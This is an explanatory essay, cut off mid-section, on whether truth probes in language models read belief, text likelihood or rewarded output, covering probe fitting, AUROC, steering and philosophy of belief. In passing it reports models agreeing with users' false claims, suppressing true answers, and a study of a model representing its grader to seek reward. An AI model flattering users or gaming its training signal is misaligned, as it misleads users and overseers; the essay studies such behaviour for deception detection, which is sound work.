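# What Truth Probes Read in Language Models: Belief, Probable Text or Rewarded Output

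## What a truth probe reads and three ways to interpret it

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true. Researchers run true and false statements through the model, record some of the numbers it computes, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Such probes are often accurate, and sometimes they are right when the model's own answer is wrong. People therefore hope to use them to detect lies or errors, but it is less clear what the probes measure.

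In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the correct answer is Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same designation, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 sampled answers. But a probe on the model's internal state gave Volvo Buses 0.465, the highest score of six candidates, and BMW 0.024.

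Something inside the model distinguished the bus maker from the engine maker, but the model's answer did not reflect this difference. A probe is a formula fitted to labelled examples, and it can succeed by picking up anything that correlates with being correct. The difference could therefore be what the model really believed, but the probe's success does not establish that.

The model's output probabilities partly explain a second case. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half were valid conclusions changed by one edit so that they no longer followed. The model answered YES every time. A probe trained only on arguments with other logical structures told valid from invalid at 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance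 and 1 is perfect. But just before a model picks a word, it has a raw score, or logit, for every candidate word. The gap between the logits for YES and NO already ranked the conclusions at 0.89 on the same scale, although it always favoured YES. When the researchers moved the cut-off, a single number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Much of what looks like knowledge hidden inside a model can therefore be present in its output probabilities, with the threshold in the wrong place. This does not explain the Volvo case, where the output probabilities favour BMW. Even there, Gemma did better when shown each candidate and asked whether it was true, with Volvo Buses tying for first place with BMW Group.

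### Tokens, layers and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports gear, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Probes take activations as input.

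After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Given "Mike Trout plays for the", an example from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, it might favour "Angels". The probability of a longer answer is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

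This is the text likelihood of the answer. The continuation to which the model assigns the highest likelihood is the most probable completion.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a large amount of text, which produces a base model. The training objective doesn't include whether the text is true, but truth can still help with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses small models and synthetic data to study how next-token training alone can produce a truth signal from such text.

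Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on instructions with good replies, and often train it to write out some reasoning before it answers. They also use human preferences. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a procedure in which people pick the better of two outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward. The rewarded output is the answer that scores highest under the training signal. It may be inaccurate, because raters often prefer a confident reply with a small error to a correct reply that hedges. The reward also depends only on the answer. As Villuri and colleagues point out, nothing in the process directly supervises the activations, so a model's answers could come to differ from what it computes.

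### Fitting a linear probe

An early study by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which Levinstein and Herrmann describe and partly rebuild, shows the basic procedure. Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They ran each statement through a model and kept the activation near its end. These models process each word using only that word and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round" the model can't represent whether the statement is true until it reaches "round". They then trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on what it had learned about a particular topic, such as cities.

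Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers of every model it covers.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network. Most later probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation x by a weight, add up the results, and squash the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

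The list of weights w gives the truth direction, and an activation scores higher the further it lies along that direction. Logistic regression is one way to find w. It picks the weights that make the correct labels most probable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical current method. It takes the activation at the final token, subtracts the average activation, leaves out b so that the direction runs through the origin, and trains on 70% of each dataset and tests on the other 30%.

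Another way to find a direction, which needs no optimisation, is to subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones: w = μ(true) − μ(false). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that this difference can match the direction of the truth feature more closely than logistic regression does. If another feature varies in the data and is not orthogonal to truth in activation space, logistic regression will tilt its direction to cancel the interference. The tilted direction separates the training data more cleanly but no longer follows the line along which truth varies.

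Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to do the task itself from information in the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that a linear probe is simple enough to read what a state encodes. Even a simple probe might still learn some of the task, however. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recover the correct result of a calculation that the model got wrong. They may have read that result from the activations, or they may have read the numbers in the question and learned to do the arithmetic.

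A probe shows at most that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by adding a vector to its activations and seeing how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave models a few Spanish–English translations labeled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabeled one, and added or subtracted the truth direction at the end of the unlabeled statement. If this makes the model label a false translation TRUE, the direction affects its output. Some directions moved the output most of the way from the model's usual response to a false statement to its usual response to a true one.

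### Scoring a probe

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. This standard interpretation comes from medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The six candidate answers in the Volvo case show how to calculate AUROC.

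| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and below "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks last. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in three of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.375. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, which gives an AUROC of 1. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 0 would mean that every incorrect answer ranked above every correct one.

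Only the order of the scores matters. The probe gave Volvo Buses a score below one half, so a cutoff at one half would have rejected it along with the other five answers. The result also depends on which items are paired. When a study pools many questions, a probe can do better by detecting easy questions, whose answers tend to be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so that differences in difficulty cannot help the probe.

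### Belief, likelihood or reward

Suppose a probe does well on all of this. On the belief reading, its score reflects what the model takes to be true. A belief here is an internal state that carries information about whether something is true, that the model uses, and that can be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann take these conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and give an example of why information alone is not enough. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are good and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but we wouldn't call them the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe could likewise turn activations into accurate verdicts that the model itself doesn't use. Researchers still often adopt the belief reading as a working assumption. For instance, *Toward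 a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats calibrated probe probabilities as estimates of the model's "epistemic support" for a statement.

On the likelihood reading, the probe's score reflects how probable the text is. People write "Tripoli is in Libya" far more often than "Tripoli is in Peru", so on many datasets a probe that detected only probable text would appear to detect truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which relies on truth probes, lists among its limitations that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

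According to the reward reading, a probe's score reflects how well an answer would do under the signal used in post-training. Researchers also find truth directions in base models, which have had no such signal (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* takes its probe from one). The reward reading can therefore only be about what post-training adds to a truth direction or how it changes one. This is a real possibility, since recent evidence indicates that models can carry information about reward and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes separated easy-to-game environments from harder ones. Steering against the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These results don't establish whether truth probes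 pick up information about reward.

Truth here is a property of the statement, and belief, likelihood and reward can each diverge from it. Marks and Tegmark point out that "Paris is in Egypt" is false even when a model produces it because it was asked for a wrong answer. Beliefs can also be false, and a perfect belief probe would then be wrong too. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 197 when asked for 14 × 14 and, when asked whether this is correct, assigns a probability of 0.86 to Yes. A probe that reads belief should presumably give 197 a high score. A low score would suggest that the probe is useful for detecting errors and would be some evidence against the belief interpretation. That evidence would not be conclusive, because the model's judgement of its own answer is also an output shaped by post-training.

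### Statements on which the readings disagree

All the interpretations predict a high score for "Paris is in France", because the sentence is true, a competent model presumably gets it right, the wording is common, and raters approve of it. A high score therefore doesn't favor any of them, and neither would a thousand high scores on similar sentences. Choosing between them requires conflict cases, which are inputs where two interpretations predict opposite scores.

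| Statement | In the world | Belief probe | Likelihood probe | Reward probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is not in Mongolia." | True | Highest | Lower | Lower |
| "Humans use only ten percent of their brains." | False | Lower | Highest | Lower |
| "You're right, Haydn was born in Lisbon", in reply to a user who insists on it | False | Lower | Lower | Highest |

The sentence about Mongolia is true but odd. Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and the model's log probability correlate at 0.85 for their plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 when they add "not". Raters have little reason to reward the Mongolia sentence. The claim about brains is a popular myth, and raters who check facts mark it down. Hardly anyone writes that Haydn, an Austrian, was born in Lisbon, but a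 user who is sure of it will be pleased if the model agrees. *Under Pressure* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human feedback systematically agree with the positions their users state.

The table assumes that the model has all three facts right and that the likelihoods come from a base model that processes each sentence without the surrounding conversation. If the model had absorbed the myth about brains, it would believe the myth, and a belief probe and a likelihood probe would both give the myth a high score. The second assumption matters because post-training raises the probability of rewarded answers, and a user's insistence raises the probability that the model repeats the user's claim. In a post-trained assistant, the reply about Lisbon may therefore be both the most probable completion and the rewarded one, which makes likelihood and reward hard to tell apart.

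Ordinary test sets contain few conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that in truthful contexts the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe fitted on them could be following either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares probes with the models' own confidence and concludes that the distinction matters only where models are confidently wrong often enough. This happens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where 39% of the confident answers were wrong. Training can also create conflicts. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models gave the same verdict on everything after reinforcement learning, but a probe fitted before that training and left unchanged still decoded the truth.

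Lu compares correct answers that the model rejects with wrong answers that it endorses, so that correctness and the model's own judgement conflict. A probe that reads correctness would rank the rejected correct answers higher, and one that reads self-judgement would rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Directions fitted to separate endorsed correct answers from rejected wrong ones often ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher.

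A direction can also be a mixture. In Lu's analysis, the direction that separates endorsed correct answers from rejected wrong ones is the sum of a correctness component and a self-judgement component, and the order of the conflict cases depends on which is stronger. A single truth direction may similarly combine belief, likelihood and reward, in which case a conflict case shows only which of them is strongest on that kind of input.

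## The view that it reads the model's belief

On the belief reading, a truth probe works because the model tracks what is true and the probe detects this. This assumes that a language model can have something like beliefs, and some researchers think that a text predictor cannot. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model knows nothing, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but people don't mean it literally when they say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was. A year earlier Emily Bender and colleagues had called such a model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

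### Why a text predictor might track truth

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching that goal. An investor may care only about her returns. She will still form beliefs about how firms will perform, because she needs them to choose her investments. In decision theory, an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world s picks the option a with the highest expected utility:

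EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The agent cares only about the utility U, but it can't calculate expected utility without P, which represents its beliefs. A model trained to predict text may similarly need beliefs to predict well. Suppose it has to continue the answer key to a geography quiz and, in another text, a list of popular myths. The answer key probably continues with something true and the list with something false, so a model that can tell true from false will predict both better.

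In their later paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a comparison with evolution. They point out that natural selection favoured people who reproduced, whether or not they believed true things, yet people still came to track the truth in at least some domains.

None of this establishes that language models have beliefs, which Levinstein and Herrmann consider largely an empirical matter. They cite work on conditions in which an organism gains nothing by learning about its environment before it acts, or even gains by misperceiving its payoffs. A language model may likewise gain little by tracking the truth when it predicts some kinds of text, since the next word after "once upon a" doesn't depend on any fact. They also leave open whether the things a model tracks amount to a model of the world. To find out, they suggest studying the hidden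 quantities a model uses to predict text, much as someone predicting coin tosses might use an estimate of the coin's bias.

### What a state must do to count as a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Nobody can pay a language model, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that its behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. But researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to compute its output.

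Harding requires such a state to carry information, be used by the network and be capable of misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies these conditions to a small network whose task includes comparing faces. The value of one internal variable depends on whether two faces show the same expression, so the variable carries information about sameness. The network needs this value to produce the right answer, so it uses the information. In a variant of the network, the corresponding part misrepresents two different inputs as the same, which helps explain the variant's wrong answer.

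Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong and a nephew who reverses them. The nephew's reversed forecasts meet the information condition but not the use condition. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to the nephew because training adjusts only the probe, penalising it for wrong verdicts, so it learns whatever available mapping turns the model's activations into correct ones. A linear probe, for example, can reverse a consistently wrong signal by giving it a negative weight.

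Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation condition adds anything. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that, even together, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and leaves the condition out of its own list. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant, because anything that can tag a sentence as true could also tag the wrong sentence. The condition is still worth checking for truth probes, since a probe that reads beliefs should share the model's mistakes.

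Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees. One of these, accuracy, requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining but assume nothing about their views on monetary policy. They require accuracy because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain why it does well. Accuracy isn't enough on its own because we can test it only on settled facts, which are usually also widely believed and easy to look up.

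Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and a model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of even and odd should add up to 1. But many properties other than truth are just as coherent, including "most Westerners believe this", so probes trained only for coherence, as in contrast-consistent search, can learn one of these instead of truth.

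If one probe works for the locations of cities and another is needed for the sizes of numbers, the representation fails the standard of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is pragmatic. A model with a separate code for each subject might still track the truth, but nobody could read its beliefs on subjects where people don't already know the answers, and those are where a belief probe would be most valuable. A more complicated method, such as one that looked at later layers for longer sentences, could still count as uniform if it worked across subjects.

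The fourth standard, use, is close to Harding's. Suppose a model recommends the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75, to someone who wants to save money. A researcher then pushes its activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 record player "because it is cheaper", this is evidence that it was using the belief. Real tests are harder to design because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem. People sometimes reveal what they believe by acting against what they say, but when a model that takes no actions contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement should count as its belief.

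### Belief among other attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats belief as part of a larger project of interpreting AI systems through their propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot outside or supposing for the sake of argument that it is. Chalmers argues that we can't understand an AI system just by listing the concepts active inside it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

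Chalmers's long-term proposal is thought logging, in which a second system records the first one's attitudes as they change. A log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A truth probe would supply only a small part of such a log. Someone has to provide the sentence, and the probe reads at best one attitude to it. It also reads activations, which in Chalmers's terms would encode currently active judgements, rather than the weights, which would encode standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France.

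Chalmers finds that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both, and that neither seems to be enough alone. Probing relies on information, and correlations are easy to find, but researchers can add evidence of use by changing activations and observing how the network behaves. His best example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers used probes to find activations that encode which squares hold black or white tiles. When they changed an activation to encode a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

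None of this requires a model to have a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal for it, and Chalmers suggests studying "generalized" attitudes that require no more than that. He says it is tricky to determine whether a language model's attitudes are about words or the world, but he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

### Truth directions that carry over between topics

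Marks and Tegmark provided much of the evidence for the belief reading in 2023. They wanted simple, uncontroversial statements that were almost certainly familiar to the models. The statements in their main datasets placed cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), translated Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") or compared numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" tend to be true.

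In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, true and false statements separated along a line. More importantly, the lines for different topics often ran in similar directions. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, although the two datasets share neither a subject nor a sentence pattern. A general representation of truth would explain this result much more easily than anything specific to numbers.

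The training data for those probes included both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark explain that such opposites help because a model might represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. This feature would separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it would get the negated statements backwards. A probe trained on both kinds therefore has to rely on a different feature.

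The lines separating true from false statements didn't always point the same way. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements with "larger" and statements with "smaller" were opposite, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. For plain and negated statements about cities, the directions were opposite in the early layers of the smaller model, at right angles in later ones, and roughly the same later still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models build up from surface features to more abstract ones, and that larger models reach more abstract features. Herrmann and Levinstein count the differences in direction as weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

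### Making a model treat false statements as true

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect the model's verdict. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements about cities, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for a label. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada, and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE. Activations over the city's name mattered, probably because they encode the city. Activations at the very end of the prompt mattered too, since the model's output layer turns them into words like "true". A third group, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, also mattered. Marks and Tegmark thought that this group might store whether the statement is true, and they fitted and tested their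 truth directions there.

They then steered the models while they labelled Spanish translations. The size of each push was the distance, along the truth direction, between the average false statement and the average true one. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect of steering false statements is:

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

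An effect of 0 means steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means steering made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For instance, if D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false ones to 0.42, the effect is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. The calculation for steering true statements towards falsity is the same with the roles reversed.

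| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
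| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

A direction found with statements about cities could almost completely reverse a model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. This is the best single result for the belief reading, because it shows that the direction carries information about truth, transfers to another topic, and is used by the model in some way.

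In the table, logistic regression and the difference of means classify the translations about equally well, but their effects on the smaller model differ greatly. The direction that logistic regression finds from number comparisons is more than 95% accurate on translations, yet it barely changes that model's verdicts. A direction can therefore separate true statements from false ones accurately without being the one the model relies on. A direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, also had a sizeable effect, which is a difficulty for the belief reading.

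*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses people's birth years to study the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. It takes one person's value along a direction and transplants it into the activation for another person. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts for the second person should move towards the first person's. According to the paper's subtitle, unregularised probes (those trained with no penalty on large weights) "favor intervention-unfaithful features", so the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best place to look for a belief.

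### Steering towards truthful answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make a model's ordinary answers more truthful. Using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, they trained a separate linear probe on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in LLaMA-7B. Most probes were near chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They report a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. The two tasks aren't quite comparable, because a probe guessing between true and false is right about half the time, while the model has to produce an answer from scratch.

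To close the gap, Li and colleagues picked the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their output in the truthful direction at every token of the answer. In the notation of the probe, each selected head's output x becomes:

x + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the truthful direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the push. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score includes informativeness because a model can avoid all falsehoods by answering "I have no comment", and stronger steering produces more of these replies. Such replies explain little of Alpaca's gain, as truthfulness alone rose by almost the same amount, from 32.7% to 66.6%. For Vicuna, another assistant built on LLaMA, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score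 only from 51.5% to 74.0%, so some of its extra truthfulness came from less informative answers.

On LLaMA-7B, the combined score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction and 42.3% with the difference of means, which suggests that the gain depends on the direction used. But when Li and colleagues had Alpaca rank fixed candidate answers by probability, steering raised how often it put a truthful one first only from 27.8% to 31.9%. If steering changed the model's beliefs, this figure should probably have risen more. The same directions helped only a little on other benchmarks, raising accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%. Li and colleagues do not claim to know what their method does to the model's internal representations.

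A newer experiment also found an effect specific to the learned direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fits a correctness direction on 200 questions and steers Qwen2-7B along it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push against the direction to the strongest push along it changed the results by 9.1 percentage points. The same test changed them by −0.8 points with a random direction and by −0.3 with a direction at right angles to the learned one, and neither change was statistically significant. The 9.1-point change is real but small if the direction is supposed to hold the model's beliefs about the answers.

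### Whether steering changes a judgement or a word

In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the model's only output was the word TRUE or FALSE, so steering may have made the model more inclined to say TRUE without changing its judgement of the translation. *How Context Shapes Truth* doesn't help to rule this out. Steering there switched the label between "True" and "False" in almost all cases for every model except Qwen, but the researchers checked only the label.

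Marks and Tegmark partly answer this objection. They found their directions using bare statements, without asking the model to judge them, so the directions don't come from activations where the model was preparing to output TRUE. They also steered at the end of the statement rather than at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the output word. This makes it unlikely that they simply raised the probability of a word. But the model uses the activations at the end of the statement when it chooses a label, so any feature encoded there could influence the choice, including one that tracks whether the statement sounds right. Such a feature could control the label without affecting anything else the model does.

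A belief should have wider consequences. The Othello network passes this kind of test, because its moves change when a tile is altered. Chalmers also discusses a language model whose weights were edited so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. The change is still shallower than a person's change of mind would be, because the model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Both examples concern particular facts, and neither shows that a general truth direction has such consequences. As of 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no comprehensive test of whether a model uses a supposed belief. The steered answers on TruthfulQA come closer to such a test than labels do, because they are whole sentences about the subject of the question.

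*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more serious. The researchers collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or by common moral standards. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but not on answers the model had changed to agree with a user. To separate general directions from specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The removed directions were the general ones. Any direction that could still separate true from false within a single kind of statement was specific to that kind.

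Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues conclude that models encode general truth but may not use it to produce truthful output. No direction here was both uniform and used by the model, which is a problem for the hope that one direction will meet all four standards. These results may also fit with Marks and Tegmark's, if a general direction mainly affects verdicts about statements and specific directions affect answers, but the models and methods differ too much to be sure.

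### Failed interventions

Several other experiments from 2026 found truth or a related property in the activations but failed to change the model's behaviour with it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but steering with small doses of the probe's direction had no effect in two of the experimental conditions. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe on Minerva-7B that tells true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy. The researchers deleted the probe's direction on 25 prompts where the model suppressed a true answer, and this restored the true answer in none of them. Deleting the direction for the false word restored the true answer in 11.

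The Minerva result is weaker evidence against belief than it looks. If the direction held the model's belief that something is false, deleting the direction would remove that belief, but there is no particular reason to expect this to make the model more truthful. Pushing along the direction would be a better test. The result does suggest that a word-specific process kept the false answers in place.

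Failures to steer are hard to interpret. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reads from an agent's activations how settled its choice of action is. Steering along a direction associated with an action did no better than adding a random vector of the same length. The paper warns against concluding that the activations don't matter, because it tried only certain layers and directions. It also lacked a positive control, a direction already known to steer this model, which would have shown that the method could work. Successful steering is therefore stronger evidence than failed steering, but the belief reading would be poorly supported if its only defense were that every failure is inconclusive.

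### Coherence in behaviour and in probes

The best evidence for coherence comes from a study without any probes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models each question in 16 ways. The questions were whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and what the result of a social science experiment would be. Some prompts asked for a probability, some for a decision and some for a response to a bet. For example, a model that maximizes expected utility should treat a 33% threshold for acting, a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2 to 1 as the same problem.

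Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its responses to a case. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula:

logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

They estimated z from some of the responses and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Many philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, the highly capable models do quite well.

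This weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's doubts about finding beliefs through behaviour. It doesn't directly support truth probes, because the study doesn't connect z to a direction in activation space. A follow-up study could check whether a probe's scores match z and whether steering along the probe's direction changes all 16 responses consistently. If steering changed only the stated probability and not the bets, the result would favour the objection about words.

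Probes have met the standard of coherence less fully. Training on plain and negated statements helps them handle "not", and Marks and Tegmark also tested them on statements joined by "and" and "or". But a probe could classify nearly all such statements correctly and still be incoherent. For example, it could score "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" higher than "Paris is in France", even though a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

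The misrepresentation condition is the least tested. Marks and Tegmark chose facts that their models almost certainly learned, so the models' beliefs about these statements are nearly always true, and a probe for belief would give the same scores as a probe for truth. TruthfulQA is more informative because models answer many of its questions incorrectly, but the 40-point gap that Li and colleagues found has two possible explanations. LLaMA may believe the myths in TruthfulQA are false and repeat them anyway because people do. Or it may believe they are true, in which case a probe that marks them as false is reading something other than belief, perhaps how myths are usually worded.

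## The view that it reads how probable the text is

A probe that marked myths as false because of how people word them would be reading a property of the text. On the likelihood view, every truth probe does something similar. Such a probe can still be accurate, because models often give true and honest statements a much higher probability than false or dishonest ones, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes.

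Pretraining makes this reading plausible. For every token of the training text, the model incurs a penalty that depends only on the probability it gave to that token:

penalty = −log₂ P(next token | tokens so far)

If a web page in the training data claims that humans use only ten percent of their brains, a model that gave "ten" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 1 bit. A model that gave it 0.01 because the claim is false receives a penalty of 6.6 bits, and training pushes it towards predicting the myth next time. Training changes the weights only to reduce this penalty, so anything a base model has learned to represent is presumably there because it helps with prediction, or as a by-product of something that does. The likelihood reading can therefore explain truth directions in base models using a quantity that everyone agrees these models compute, while the belief reading has to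 add another quantity.

### Predicting words and judging claims

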